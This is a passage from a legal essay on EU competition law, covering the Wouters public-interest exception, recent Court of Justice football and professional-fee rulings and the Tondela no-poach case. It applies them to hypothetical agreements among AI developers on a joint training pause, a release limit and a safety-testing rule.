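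The Court agreed with the governing bodies that football teams have to play under the same rules and within one match calendar, and should earn their places by results. A federation may therefore require prior approval for new competitions and punish clubs that ignore this requirement. According to the Madrid court, however, no criteria or procedures limited how FIFA and UEFA used this power, although both organised and marketed competitions of their own. The Court held that, without such limits, the approval rules and sanctions restricted competition by object, so the public-interest exception was unavailable however good their aims.

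FIFA and UEFA could still invoke Article 101(3), but the Court indicated that they were unlikely to succeed because their rules allowed them to prevent all competition in the market. The Court did not decide whether the Super League itself should be approved. In May 2024 the Madrid court ruled against FIFA and UEFA. Most of the founding clubs had left the project long before then.

A federation can probably still refuse a closed league if it decides under clear criteria published in advance. Weatherill, an EU lawyer at Oxford, reads the judgment this way in *Changing the law without admitting it* (2024), because he thinks such a rule would have the object of defending sporting merit rather than restricting competition. This reading matters for the release limit, which would also keep one kind of product off the market for a stated reason.

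### The home-grown players

*Royal Antwerp* concerns rules that require clubs to list a minimum number of players trained at the club or elsewhere in the same country. UEFA adopted its rule in 2005. It caps the list at 25 players, at least eight of whom must be home-grown, according to Football Legal's *CJEU, Case C-680/21, 21 December 2023, Royal Antwerp Football Club* (2023). The Belgian football association had a similar rule. A professional player and the club Royal Antwerp challenged both rules in a Brussels court.

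The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-680/21* (2023), explains that clubs compete by recruiting talented players, wherever they were trained, and that the rules limit this recruitment. But the Court left it to the Brussels court to decide whether the rules restrict competition by object or by effect. If the restriction is by effect, the football bodies may still show that the rules pursue a legitimate objective and are strictly necessary for it. If it is by object, they can rely only on Article 101(3).

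Wathelet, Budzinski and Picod (2026) suggest in *The Royal Antwerp FC Judgment (C-680/21)* that this may prove to be the most structurally significant of the three judgments. It is also the closest to the testing rule, because the home-grown rules likewise impose a common standard on competitors without giving anyone a veto over newcomers. A court therefore cannot condemn either set of rules just by pointing to an unchecked power.

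### A court must now look at object first

Paragraph 111 of *International Skating Union* contains the three-step test, and paragraph 112 gives the swimmers' case as an example of a rule that passed it. Paragraph 113 confines the exception to rules that merely have an inherent effect of restricting competition, because they limit what some companies may do. The exception does not apply to a rule harmful enough to count as a restriction by object. Under paragraph 114, such a rule can escape the prohibition only by meeting all the conditions of Article 101(3). Paragraphs 186 and 187 of *Superleague* and paragraph 115 of *Royal Antwerp* set the same limit.

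The Court gave two reasons in *Superleague*. It had long held that companies cannot escape a finding of restriction by object merely by proving that they meant no harm to competition or that they also pursued legitimate aims. It also thought Article 101 had to be consistent with Article 102, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position.

The judgments therefore changed the order of the analysis. Weatherill explains that under *Wouters*, a court that found a rule passed the public-interest test never had to ask whether it restricted competition by object or by effect. The court must now begin with the rule's object, which it judges from the rule's content, its economic and legal context and its objectives. It considers whether the exception applies only if the rule is not a restriction by object.

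The exception remains largely unchanged for restrictions by effect. The judgments also settled that the association that made the rule must prove that the exception applies, a point Regulation 1/2003 does not address. In *Royal Antwerp* the Court asked for "convincing arguments and evidence", the phrase it uses for companies that rely on Article 101(3).

The classification of the release limit determines what the Developers' Association has to prove. If a court finds that the limit restricts competition by effect, the Association has to show that holding back a model that breaks into 20 or more networks is a necessary and proportionate way to prevent real break-ins. If the court finds a restriction by object, that evidence is not enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Superleague* that objectives, "however laudable they may be", do not relieve an association of proving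 genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains that compensate for the harm to competition and benefit all the groups of users affected. The Association would have to come close to quantifying what its customers gain from not being able to buy the model.

Restrictive rules may still qualify for exemption under Article 101(3). FIFA's statutes also gave it and UEFA exclusive control over selling the rights to their competitions, which prevented clubs from selling the rights to their own matches. FIFA and UEFA argued that joint selling lets them share the money with smaller and amateur clubs. The Court found this convincing at first sight but left the Madrid court to check it, particularly against the accounts. AI developers would find it harder to support a safety rule with accounts, because its benefit would be a disaster avoided.

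### Dominant companies

*Superleague* also brought the exception into Article 102. In *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* the Court had presented the exception as a limit on Article 101(1), but in *Superleague* it discussed it under a heading that named both articles. It held that the exception cannot cover conduct that infringes Article 102 by its very nature, such as FIFA's and UEFA's unchecked power over rival competitions. Article 102 applies to dominant companies, meaning those strong enough to act largely without regard to their competitors and customers. It expressly covers abuse by "one or more undertakings", so several companies can be dominant together.

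The exception therefore seems able to cover other conduct by a dominant body, and Weatherill reads the judgment this way. The Court did not apply the exception to any such conduct, so this remains an inference. It could matter to the five developers, given their combined market share. If they were collectively dominant, a claimant could challenge the testing rule or the release limit under both articles, and the developers would want the public-interest defence to be available under both. Where the defence is unavailable under Article 102, a dominant company can still try to justify its conduct as objectively necessary or as efficient enough to outweigh the harm, but the Court requires convincing evidence for that too.

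### Notaries, lawyers and a midfielder

The Court applied the limit outside sport within a month, in *Lietuvos notarų rūmai* (18 January 2024). The Lithuanian Chamber of Notaries had adopted common instructions on how its members should calculate their fees. The notaries said they wanted to ensure equal treatment, protect notaries from unjustified liability by standardising their practice, and fill a gap in the regulations. They also feared that people would otherwise hesitate to pledge property whose value nobody had established. The Court strongly suggested that the instructions fixed prices between competitors and so restricted competition by object, but left the final decision to the Lithuanian court. If the instructions did restrict competition by object, none of these aims could justify them under the exception.

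A week later, in *Em akaunt BG*, the Court considered the minimum fees that a Bulgarian lawyers' body had set. It again found horizontal price-fixing (price-fixing between competitors) and held that such restrictions "may not in any event be justified by the pursuit of 'legitimate objectives'". Different chambers of the Court decided the two cases and relied on different judgments from December. The notaries' ruling cites *Royal Antwerp* three times, and the lawyers' ruling cites *Superleague* three times.

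The notaries and lawyers were setting the price of their own work, and Weatherill thinks they had a direct economic interest in the result. He contrasts them with FIFA, which had capped the fees of players' agents without earning anything from the cap. In February 2024 he thought it at least plausible that the Court would not treat FIFA's rules as a restriction by object. If a rule is suspect partly because its makers profit from it, that test is hard to apply to AI developers, because a release limit reduces their sales but a joint pause could spare all of them the expense of the next training run.

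*FIFA v BZ*, decided on 4 October 2024, showed that the limit also reaches rules that do not directly fix prices. Lokomotiv Moscow ended the contract of the claimant, the French midfielder Lassana Diarra, in 2014 after a dispute, and FIFA's disputes body ordered him to pay the club 10.5 million euros. The Belgian club Charleroi offered him a job on condition that it would not have to share this debt and that he could be registered to play. Under FIFA's rules, a new club was jointly liable for such compensation, and football authorities could withhold the certificate that a player needs to move between countries. The new club could also be banned from signing players, because FIFA presumed that it had encouraged the player to break his contract. Charleroi did not get the assurances it wanted, and Diarra sued for lost income.

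FIFA argued that its rules protected the stability of contracts and teams. The Court held that they did restrict competition by object. In its view they worked like a no-poach agreement, in which employers promise not to hire one another's staff, because clubs could hardly recruit a player who had left his contract without the old club's consent. FIFA therefore could not use the exception, and only Article 101(3) remained. Under the rules on the free movement of workers, by contrast, the Court did consider FIFA's aims, and it found that the rules went further than necessary in several respects. (In 2026 it returned to recruitment between clubs in *Tondela*.)

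### Did the law change?

Weatherill accuses the Court of inventing the limit on 21 December 2023 and then pretending that it had always been there. In *Superleague*, the Court claimed that one part of the limit was already "implicitly but necessarily apparent" from *MOTOE*, a 2008 judgment about the Greek motorcycling association's power to block rival races. Weatherill takes the word "implicitly" as evidence that the Court was changing the law. He adds that it could have openly admitted departing from earlier decisions, as it did in *Keck and Mithouard* (1993), a case on the free movement of goods.

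Pablo Ibáñez Colomo takes the opposite view in Chillin'Competition. He admits that no earlier judgment had stated the limit explicitly, but he finds it a natural reading of them. He understands the exception to depend on a restraint's aim, so in his view the new limit does not narrow it, because any rule that deserves the exception would never have been a restriction by object. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court in *FIFA v BZ*, also saw more continuity than change, and called the December judgments "a considerable effort of synthesising and summarising prior case-law".

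The table lists the most important earlier judgments to check against both readings, including several that the Court cited in support of the limit.

| Judgment | What the companies or the state had done | How the Court dealt with public-interest aims |
|---|---|---|
| *Wouters* (2002) | Banned partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The claimants called this a restriction by object. | Found restrictive effects and applied the exception |
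| *MOTOE* (2008) | Gave a Greek motorcycling body power over rival races | Condemned the power under Article 102 without considering the exception |
| *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008) | Agreed to cut Irish beef-processing capacity | Found that the plan had an anticompetitive object, and allowed the industry's reasons to count only under Article 101(3) |
| *Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas* (2013) | Controlled the market for training Portuguese accountants | Found restrictive effects, considered the exception and rejected it |
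| *API* (2014) | Set minimum costs below which Italian hauliers could not price their services | Considered road safety, then found that the minimum went further than necessary |
| *CHEZ Elektro* (2017) | Set minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers | Referred the national court to the exception |

*Beef Industry Development Society* is the best support for the view that there was continuity, and the Court cited it for the limit in December 2023. But the beef processors had a commercial aim, to rescue their industry from overcapacity, so the judgment does not show how the Court would have treated a restriction by object with an aim like the Dutch Bar's.

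*API* suggests instead that the limit was new. Minimum prices between competitors are about as close to a restriction by object as a rule can be, so if the limit had already existed, the Court could have dismissed the road-safety argument on that ground alone. Instead it examined the argument, noting that rules on drivers' hours and rest protected road users more directly than a price floor did.

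The clearest evidence is paragraph 53 of *CHEZ Elektro*, where the Court wrote that making an association's decision mandatory does not necessarily infringe Article 101(1), even if the decision "has the object or effect of restricting competition". In *Em akaunt BG*, the Court said it had mentioned the exception only in case the national court, after looking at all the facts, found a restriction by effect and not by object. Weatherill calls this "a shameless re-writing of the earlier judgment". The Court did lack some of the facts in 2017, and it left the decision to the national court, but this does not explain why it wrote "object or effect".

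The history of the skating case also counts against the Court of Justice's view that the limit was already implicit. In 2017 the Commission found that the ISU's rules restricted competition by object, yet it still examined whether legitimate aims took them outside Article 101(1). It may have done so out of caution, since it had also found a restriction by effect. But in 2020 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, relied on object alone and still considered the exception. The Court of Justice noted this in paragraph 148 of its judgment and held that it did not affect the result, because the exception was irrelevant to restrictions by object.

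Weatherill's criticism needs one qualification, because the phrase "implicitly but necessarily apparent" refers only to conduct that infringes Article 102 by its nature. The Court was more careful about restrictions by object in *Superleague*. It gave its own reasons for the limit and cited *API* and *CHEZ Elektro* with the words "to that effect", which it uses for cases that support a point without stating it. It did not make the stronger claim about its earlier case law until January 2024.

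Ibáñez Colomo's argument is also hard to reconcile with the January cases. If the exception and the finding of a restriction by object were two parts of a single question, a court could start with either and reach the same result. But in the notaries' case, once the Court had classified the common instructions as price-fixing, it treated their aims as irrelevant and did not ask whether they were genuinely necessary to protect notaries or their clients. It was equally firm about the Bulgarian minimum fees. His reading could still be right about rules whose public purpose is plain from their content and context, such as the ban on doping. But for a rule that looks like an ordinary cartel, the result depends on which part the court considers first.

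I therefore think Weatherill is right that the Court changed the law, though it changed less than his complaint might suggest. None of the judgments in the table let a rule through after classifying it as a restriction by object. But until December 2023 a defendant could still argue for that result, and the Court had sometimes taken the argument seriously. The December judgments removed that argument. Defenders of a joint pause would have needed it more than defenders of most other rules, because a pause openly limits technical development.

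### Arguments over the limit

The first argument for the limit is that it makes the law more predictable. Weatherill suspects that some judges had come to see the exception as an unprincipled way around competition law. The Treaty sets out the conditions of Article 101(3), and decades of decisions explain them, but the Court had never said how serious a restriction had to be before the public interest could not excuse it. Price-fixers can usually give a respectable reason for what they do, and the notaries gave several. Without the limit, a court would have to examine every such reason, and associations would have an incentive to invent more.

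Another argument comes from free-movement law, from which the Court probably borrowed the exception. There, a state that openly discriminates against foreign goods can rely only on the exceptions written into the Treaty, not on the unwritten *Cassis de Dijon* justifications. Weatherill is tempted to think the Court has now given competition law a matching structure, in which a restriction by object would correspond to open discrimination and Article 101(3) to the written exceptions. But he warns that judges have struggled to define discrimination, especially in environmental cases, and that restriction by object is just as hard to define.

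Ben Van Rompuy, whose post on the scope of the exception Weatherill quotes, thinks the limit was "a wholly unnecessary move". A court could instead count the seriousness of the restriction against the rule when it assesses proportionality. *Superleague* supports him. The Court also examined the same rules under the freedom to provide services, where public-interest aims could still justify a restriction, and the rules failed there too because they lacked clear criteria. Giorgio Monti, another competition scholar, found the Court's position "illogical" and "confusing".

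The critics' most serious objection concerns Article 101(3). Weatherill doubts that it suits bodies that act for a mixture of economic and other reasons, so he hopes the Court will not interpret restriction by object too broadly. The Court wanted FIFA and UEFA to prove quantifiable gains, which illustrates his worry. A federation may be able to show how much money reaches amateur clubs, but it cannot easily measure fairness. Developers who agreed on a safety rule would have the same difficulty, and it is also uncertain how far benefits to people who are not their customers count.

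The limit also separates free-movement law from competition law, which *Wouters* had brought together. Under free-movement law, a state may defend price regulation on public-interest grounds, as Italy could for its lawyers' minimum fees in *Cipolla* (2006). A professional body that adopts a similar tariff can make the same defence under free-movement law, but not under Article 101 if the court finds a restriction by object. One reason to treat the state and the professional body differently is that a minister who sets lawyers' fees does not collect them. That reason weakens when the rule-makers gain little from their rule, which a proportionality test could take into account.

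## When is an agreement anticompetitive by object, and can its purpose save it?

The Wouters exception no longer covers restrictions by object, so companies with a public-interest defence need to know how courts identify such restrictions. On 30 April 2026, in *Tondela*, a case about Portuguese football clubs, the Court of Justice accepted that an agreement's aim can count against classifying it as a restriction by object if that aim concerns competition itself.

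### How much harm is enough?

Authorities that classify an agreement as anticompetitive by object avoid the slow and expensive work of proving its effects. The risk is that they use this category for agreements whose harm is doubtful, and for a while the Court seemed to encourage this.

In *Allianz Hungária* (2013), Hungarian insurers paid car dealers for repairs at rates that depended partly on how many of the insurers' policies the dealers sold. The Court said this could be a restriction by object, depending on factors such as the insurers' market power and the other ways of selling insurance. According to Competition Bulletin's *Tondela* (2026), many lawyers criticised the judgment for blurring the line between object and effect, and some said the Court had wrongly taken its description of the relevant context from cases about effects.

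The Court was stricter about what counts as a restriction by object a year later in *Cartes Bancaires*. The main French banks ran a joint card system that let one bank's customers pay in shops served by another. In 2002 the system introduced fees that fell mainly on members that issued many cards but signed up few shops. New entrants were often in this position, and the Commission thought the big banks were protecting themselves from these entrants. The General Court agreed that the fees restricted competition by object. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling because the fees were meant to make members pay towards a network that others had built up, which is not harmful by nature. The fees could still have harmful effects, and in 2016 the General Court upheld the Commission's decision on that ground.

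Measures are anticompetitive by object if they "reveal in themselves a sufficient degree of harm to competition", according to the press summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-67/13 P Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v Commission* (2014). In a passage quoted by the law firm Morais Leitão, the Court explains that it keeps this category narrow because otherwise the Commission would not have to prove the effects of agreements not shown to be harmful by nature.

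*Budapest Bank* (2020) went further, because the agreement looked like price-fixing. Hungarian banks had agreed on a uniform fee that a shop's bank would pay to the customer's bank for each card payment. The Court held that this was not a restriction by object unless its wording, aims and context showed enough harm to competition, and it found too little experience with such agreements to presume harm. The Hungarian court also had to consider any evidence that the fees would have been higher without the agreement. Advocate General Michal Bobek had advised the Court that an authority can assume an agreement is a restriction by object if it looks like one, unless something about it seems odd at first sight.

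### Content, context and aims

The Court of Justice of the European Union restated the test in *Superleague* (2023) and repeated it, with some added detail, in *CD Tondela and Others* (2026). A court first asks whether the agreement's content resembles a form of coordination that is harmful by nature, such as one of the examples listed in Article 101(1). Such a resemblance is a strong sign of an anticompetitive object but is never enough on its own.

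The court then considers the economic and legal context, including the goods or services involved and how the market really works. For a cartel that divides up a market or keeps out potential competitors, it can limit this analysis to what is strictly necessary. For less obviously harmful conduct, it must examine the context in depth, including any relevant regulatory framework, and it can find a restriction by object only if the conduct has a "manifest anticompetitive rationale". In either case, the context may show that the agreement is not harmful enough to be a restriction by object.

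The court does not have to examine the agreement's effects, good or bad. This rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Competition Bulletin points out that a court that studies a market's structure in depth has already done much of an effects analysis.

Finally, the court determines the agreement's objective aims from a competition standpoint, which may differ from what the companies had in mind. Suppose two ferry companies serving the same island agree to stop their late sailings, and their only motive is to let exhausted crews rest. Islanders can then no longer take a ferry at night, and neither company can win customers by offering a late sailing. From a competition standpoint, the agreement's aim is to reduce the service.

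In *Cartes Bancaires* the Court said that an authority need not prove that the parties intended to restrict competition, but may take such an intention into account. An email about crushing a new rival can therefore be used against a company, but a wish to protect the public will not save it. A court must give precise reasons why the agreement is or is not harmful enough to be a restriction by object.

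### The Portuguese clubs

Portugal's professional football league suspended its two divisions on 12 March 2020, with ten rounds of matches left. The season had been due to end on 30 June. About a third of the players' contracts ended that day, according to Friedrich Preetz, a competition lawyer, in Wolters Kluwer's *No-Poach Agreements and the “by object” v “by effect” Clásico*. The clubs worried that they would run out of money for wages and that unpaid players would leave for richer rivals.

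The league negotiated with the players' union. On 7 April it announced that the union had agreed to extend contracts until the season actually ended, but that the two sides had not agreed on pay cuts. The same day, the First Division clubs decided by videoconference that none of them would hire a player who unilaterally ended his contract "citing difficulties caused by the COVID-19 pandemic", or because of an exceptional decision such as extending the season. Most Second Division clubs joined them the next day.

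The Portuguese competition authority suspended the agreement in May 2020. In April 2022 it found a restriction by object and fined the clubs and the league about 11.3 million euros in total, according to Ashurst's *Moving the goalposts*. Most of the clubs appealed to Portugal's competition court, which agreed that no-poach agreements generally restrict competition by object but doubted that this one did. It asked the Court of Justice for guidance. The European Commission supported the authority and argued that the agreement restricted competition by object whatever its economic context.

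The Court of Justice first considered whether the agreement restricted competition by object. It called the agreement's content "a manifest restriction" of an essential form of competition between clubs. Article 101(1) prohibits companies from sharing out sources of supply, and the clubs were sharing out players. A player who cannot move to a rival club has less bargaining power with his own, so the agreement could also affect wages even though it did not fix them.

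The Court then considered the context. Football clubs need one another more than most competitors do, because a league with only one good team would struggle to sell tickets or sponsorship. The pandemic had also made it uncertain whether the season would resume and when it would end. The Court held that neither a pandemic nor the special place of sport in the Treaty could by itself justify an exception to Article 101(1), but that the Portuguese court must take these circumstances into account.

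The Court held that the Portuguese court could validly find that the agreement had two aims. The first, restricting the recruitment of players, was anticompetitive. The second was favourable to competition, because it kept squads stable so that the season could finish fairly. Otherwise richer clubs could have bought players from poorer ones for the last matches, strengthening themselves and weakening their opponents.

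The Court concluded that such an agreement must count as a restriction by object unless an examination of its content, aims and context reveals specific reasons why it should not. It left that examination to the Portuguese court. The Court started from the opposite position in *Budapest Bank*, where the fee agreement was not a restriction by object unless the examination showed that it was. The difference seems to come from experience, since few people doubt that no-poach agreements usually harm workers.

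In *FIFA v BZ*, Lassana Diarra's case, the Court had also accepted that a football association may want to keep squads stable during a season, but it still found FIFA's rules to be a restriction by object. Those rules applied every year across the EU. The Portuguese agreement dealt with one interrupted season in one country, which gives the Portuguese court a reason to treat it differently.

Some details of the agreement may still count against the clubs. The Court accepted that stable squads require clubs to avoid late transfers, but not that they require a player to stay at a club that has stopped paying him. The announcement of 7 April made no exception for unpaid players. It also mentioned only players who ended their contracts, whereas much of the argument about fairness concerned contracts that would expire, which the union had already agreed to extend. An opponent could say that the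 clubs' real gain was a stronger position in the argument about pay cuts. The Commission did argue that the clubs had tried to use their market power over their employees during a crisis.

### Competition-related aims and public-interest aims

The most important limit is in paragraph 87 of the judgment. Responding to arguments from the Commission and the Portuguese authority, the Court held that the clubs' situation was "fundamentally different" from that of companies whose other aims are "possibly legitimate but neutral from a competition standpoint". Such aims do not decide whether an agreement restricts competition by object, and matter only later, under the Wouters exception.

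The testing rule could serve both kinds of aim. A hospital choosing between two models could compare their published scores, which would give developers a reason to compete on safety. That aim is competition-related, but the developers would probably care more about preventing break-ins, which is a public-interest aim.

| What the developers say about the testing rule | When the court asks about object | When the court asks about the Wouters exception |
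|---|---|---|
| "We sincerely wanted to act responsibly." | Not decisive | Not enough without evidence that the rule serves a legitimate objective |
| "Customers can compare models by their safety." | Counts, and may help show that the rule is not harmful by nature | Counts only if it is also a public-interest objective |
| "Fewer criminals will break into hospitals." | Not decisive | Can justify the rule if it is necessary and proportionate |

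A competition-related aim does not make an agreement lawful. It only helps persuade the court that the agreement's effects need examining, and the authority may then prove that they are harmful. In *Tondela* the Court discussed justification separately, after the object question. It held that the orderly running of sporting competitions is a legitimate public-interest objective, and left the Portuguese court to decide, if it reached that question, whether the agreement was suitable, necessary and proportionate.

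The aim of keeping squads stable therefore counted at both stages. At the object stage, stable squads protected competition between clubs, and at the later stage they served the public interest in a properly run league. This overlap arises easily in sport because "competition" can mean both rivalry between businesses and the contest on the pitch. The Court linked the two by explaining that a club's position on the markets for tickets and sponsorship depends on its part in the contest. This link is the weakest part of the reasoning, because a contest between teams is not a market.

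### The Advocate General and his critics

Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou (2025), who advised the Court in the case, noted in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 15 May 2025* that Europe's competition authorities had acknowledged in March 2020 that businesses might need to cooperate during the crisis. Like the Court, he thought that most no-poach agreements restrict competition by object. But he told the Commission that "context always matters", and he found the harm caused by this agreement "anything but straightforward", as White & Case's *More nuanced approach to the assessment of no-poach agreements* reports.

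His reasons were that the agreement, as he understood it, would last only until the end of the season, that players could still join foreign clubs at any time, and that they would earn more from their clubs than from the state's temporary unemployment scheme. He concluded that the agreement should not count as a restriction by object if its "genuine rationale" was to keep the competition fair, as quoted in Bristows' *Context always matters*. This wording could suggest that the clubs' sincerity matters. The Court avoided it and asked about objective aims instead.

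Emiliou also thought a predictable league would bore supporters and put off sponsors and broadcasters, leaving both clubs and players worse off. He criticised the competition authority for not properly answering questions about harm to consumers. Giorgio Monti, in Wolters Kluwer's *Justifications for Anticompetitive Agreements*, found this puzzling because he thinks an authority only needs to show harm on one side of the market, here the players' side, and that benefits elsewhere belong under Article 101(3). Preetz agrees, and sees no reason to treat agreements about workers differently from agreements about goods.

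The Court adopted Emiliou's point about stable squads but did not rely on broadcasters' happiness. This answers part of Monti's objection. In addition, a court that considers a pro-competitive aim at the object stage is deciding whether the harm is obvious enough to presume, not balancing benefits against harm as it would under Article 101(3).

The rest of Monti's objection is harder to answer, because much more now depends on whether an agreement is classified as a restriction by object. Before December 2023, a company that avoided that classification mainly gained the right to have the agreement's effects examined. Now it can also invoke the Wouters exception. If a court accepts weak claims about competition at the object stage, companies can use them to reach a public-interest defence that the Court of Justice meant to deny them. Monti's own approach would avoid this problem, because he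 disagrees with the 2023 limit and would let public-interest aims justify restrictions by object too.

### Wider and narrower readings

Under the judgment in Case C-133/24, an agreement's pro-competitive aim can help to show that it is not a restriction by object. The press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026), said that the agreement "can potentially be compatible with EU law". DeBandt's *CD Tondela (C-133/24)* goes further, saying the Court decided that a restriction by object may be compatible with Article 101 if it also has a pro-competitive aim. This is wrong if it means that such an aim can excuse a restriction by object.

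Another wide reading, based on the earlier cases, is harder to dismiss. In *EU Competition Law and Sports*, Ibáñez Colomo (2024) accepted that a governing body's legitimate objectives could suggest that its rules are not restrictive by nature, without requiring those objectives to concern competition. Paragraph 87 seems to contradict him, at least for neutral aims that a company offers as its main answer.

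Clifford Chance's *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls neutral objectives "simply irrelevant" to the classification. But the Court said only that legitimate objectives are "not decisive", which is a weaker claim. Competition Bulletin takes the more cautious view that neutral aims will be irrelevant or at least less relevant.

A public purpose can probably still influence how an agreement is classified, through the context of the agreement. In *Tondela* the Court considered the special features of football, the role of its governing bodies and the regulatory framework before it turned to the agreement's aims. A court examining a ban on doping would likewise want to know how sport works and why it has such bans, even if athletes' health is neutral from a competition standpoint. Two agreements with similar wording could then be classified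 differently because one of them fits into an accepted system of rules. This makes the distinction in paragraph 87 less clear than it looks, though it does not help companies that merely announce a good cause.

Commentators also disagree about how hard it is to avoid the classification. *Sunny side up* (Shardlow-Wrest, King and Lightbown, 2026) calls restriction by object the "clear default position" for agreements of this type. Clifford Chance's *Can a No-Poach Agreement Be Justified?* (2026) calls it a rebuttable presumption. That goes slightly too far if it suggests a formal change in the burden of proof, because Regulation 1/2003 still requires the authority to prove the infringement. But in practice, the companies will have to point out what is unusual about their agreement. Ashurst thinks the Court hinted that the Portuguese court was unlikely to find a restriction by object. Both views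 are plausible because the Court combined a strict starting point with a sympathetic account of the clubs' situation. The Portuguese court had not yet applied the ruling when Shardlow-Wrest and her colleagues wrote in May 2026.

It is also unclear which type of agreement the clubs had made. According to Competition Bulletin, the Court put it among the manifestly harmful ones, next to cartels, yet still allowed the context to save it. Clifford Chance places it among the less obvious ones, which would explain why the Court examined the context at such length. The judgment supports both views, because the Court compared the agreement to a cartel that shares out supplies but then went well beyond the strictly necessary analysis that is enough for cartels. If Competition Bulletin is right, even an agreement that looks like a cartel can escape the classification if its context is unusual enough.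 Competition Bulletin also warns that closer attention to context could hurt companies by revealing that a seemingly harmless agreement is a restriction by object.

*Tondela*'s usefulness to other industries depends on whether they can find a competition-related aim as convincing as a fair league. Hogan Lovells' *After the whistle for no-poach agreements*, which Preetz co-wrote, predicts that few will succeed and notes that wanting to avoid the cost of losing staff would not be enough. But the French banks in *Cartes Bancaires* succeeded at the object stage because their fees addressed a real problem in running a shared network. The Court of Justice will also have to consider how far the sporting argument extends. In May 2025, a Lithuanian court asked it whether basketball clubs restricted competition by object when they agreed not to pay their players' salaries during the pandemic. Those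 clubs would find it harder than the clubs in *Tondela* to argue that their agreement protected sporting competition, because they could have kept all their players and still paid them.

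## Would a joint pause or release limit on AI be a restriction by object?

Two of the three example rules fit the wording of Article 101(1)(b), which covers agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. The joint pause would stop five rivals from training larger models for a year, which limits technical development and probably investment, since training is one of a developer's largest costs. The release limit would keep some models off the market, which limits production. The testing rule limits neither technical development nor production, though its notice period can delay a launch by a month.

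Since *Tondela*, such a resemblance is a strong sign of an anticompetitive object, but a court must still examine the agreement's context and aims. No European court or authority has done this for an agreement between AI developers to slow down. The closest precedents concern agreements among Irish beef processors and among German makers of diesel cars.

### The Irish beef plan

In 1998 a study for the Irish government and the beef industry found that the country's processing plants could slaughter far more cattle than farmers were sending them. In 2002 the ten main processors, with about 93 per cent of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to cut capacity by about a quarter. The processors that stayed in the industry would pay the others to close their plants, stay out of Irish beef processing for two years and keep their land out of it for five. Those leaving could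 sell their equipment only abroad, or to the remaining processors as spares. The remaining processors would fund the payments with a levy of 2 euros on each animal up to their usual volume and 11 euros on each animal above it.

Ireland's Competition Authority sued to stop the plan and lost in the High Court in 2006. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the plan restricted competition by object. BIDS argued that the plan would not hurt consumers and was meant only to make the industry more competitive by removing excess capacity.

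The Court ruled against BIDS in November 2008. It held that an agreement can have an anticompetitive object even if the companies also pursue legitimate aims, and that BIDS could rely on the crisis in its industry only under Article 101(3). Without the plan, the processors would have had to compete harder or merge to get the same result. The Court also objected to the levy of 11 euros per extra animal because it would discourage processors from growing. The Irish courts still had to decide whether the plan met the conditions for exemption, but BIDS dropped its claim in 2011.

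Developers who want a joint pause describe a problem like that of the processors in the Irish case, each of whom would have gained if the others had closed plants, though none wanted to go first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a race to the bottom on safety in which every AI company would be better off if all cooperated, but each has a reason to defect. After the Irish case, this argument can help companies under Article 101(3), but it does little to keep their agreement out of the object category.

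The levy is the most useful detail for judging the pause, which caps each developer at the computing power of its own largest past training run. If the leader's largest run used ten times as much as the smallest developer's, the pause would preserve that gap for a year, much as the levy would have preserved the processors' shares. Safety does not explain these separate caps well, because the smallest developer's next model would probably be less dangerous than the one the leader already has. A single cap for all five developers, set just below the size of the model that triggered the pause, would let the smaller ones catch up.

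It helps the developers that their pause ends after twelve months, whereas the Irish plan would have changed the structure of the industry for good. A court can take that into account when it looks at the context. The developers would also point out that they want to prevent break-ins, while the processors wanted to make money. That difference is not decisive at this stage, because preventing break-ins is neutral from a competition standpoint.

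### The car makers and the exhaust fumes

From June 2009 to October 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Using more AdBlue could make the exhaust cleaner, but it required a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each could then be fairly sure that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they all had the technology to do it.

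In July 2021 the European Commission found that this was a restriction by object under Article 101(1)(b), which covers limits on technical development. It fined Volkswagen about 502 million euros and BMW about 373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before condemned a cartel only for restricting technical development, without price-fixing or customer sharing, so it cut the fines by 20 per cent. The companies settled, so no court has reviewed the decision.

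The decision counts against a joint pause. Under it, rivals can restrict competition by object without agreeing on prices, and the novelty of their agreement may reduce their fine but does not excuse the infringement. A joint pause would also limit technical development more openly than the car makers' agreement did, because the car makers kept developing their exhaust systems and agreed only not to make them as good as they could.

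The decision is more encouraging for the other two rules, because the car makers had restrained the kind of innovation that safety rules are meant to encourage. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, made a related point in a report by the French technology site Clubic, saying that AI companies could face accusations of fixing quality if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. The testing rule and the release limit, by contrast, go beyond what the law requires and leave each developer free to do more. The Commission also told the car makers that some of their cooperation raised no concerns, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, talks on the quality of AdBlue and joint work on dosing software. The Intrusion Test looks similar, since it gives the industry a common method of measurement.

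This argument works only while the rule is a minimum. Suppose one of the five developers wants to advertise that it holds back any model that breaks into five networks, and the others persuade it to keep its threshold at 20 so that customers do not start asking for more. The release limit has then become a ceiling on safety, and the developers are in the same position as the car makers. The Developers' Association could reduce this risk by stating in the rule that members may adopt and publicise stricter thresholds.

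The developers would have trouble extending the argument to the joint pause by saying that it restrains only dangerous innovation, because the same training run that makes a model better at breaking into networks usually makes it better at the programming that customers pay for. Article 101(1)(b) also refers to technical development in general, without distinguishing useful development from harmful development.

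### What counts in favour of the object label

A court would first notice that the five developers are direct rivals who make most of the sales in the EU. They compete largely on how capable their models are, and the joint pause suspends that competition for a year while customers keep paying for subscriptions. It also spares each developer the cost of its next big training run. An opponent would argue that a company might like such an agreement for purely financial reasons, particularly as Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed for stock-market listings in the summer of 2026, according to Clubic.

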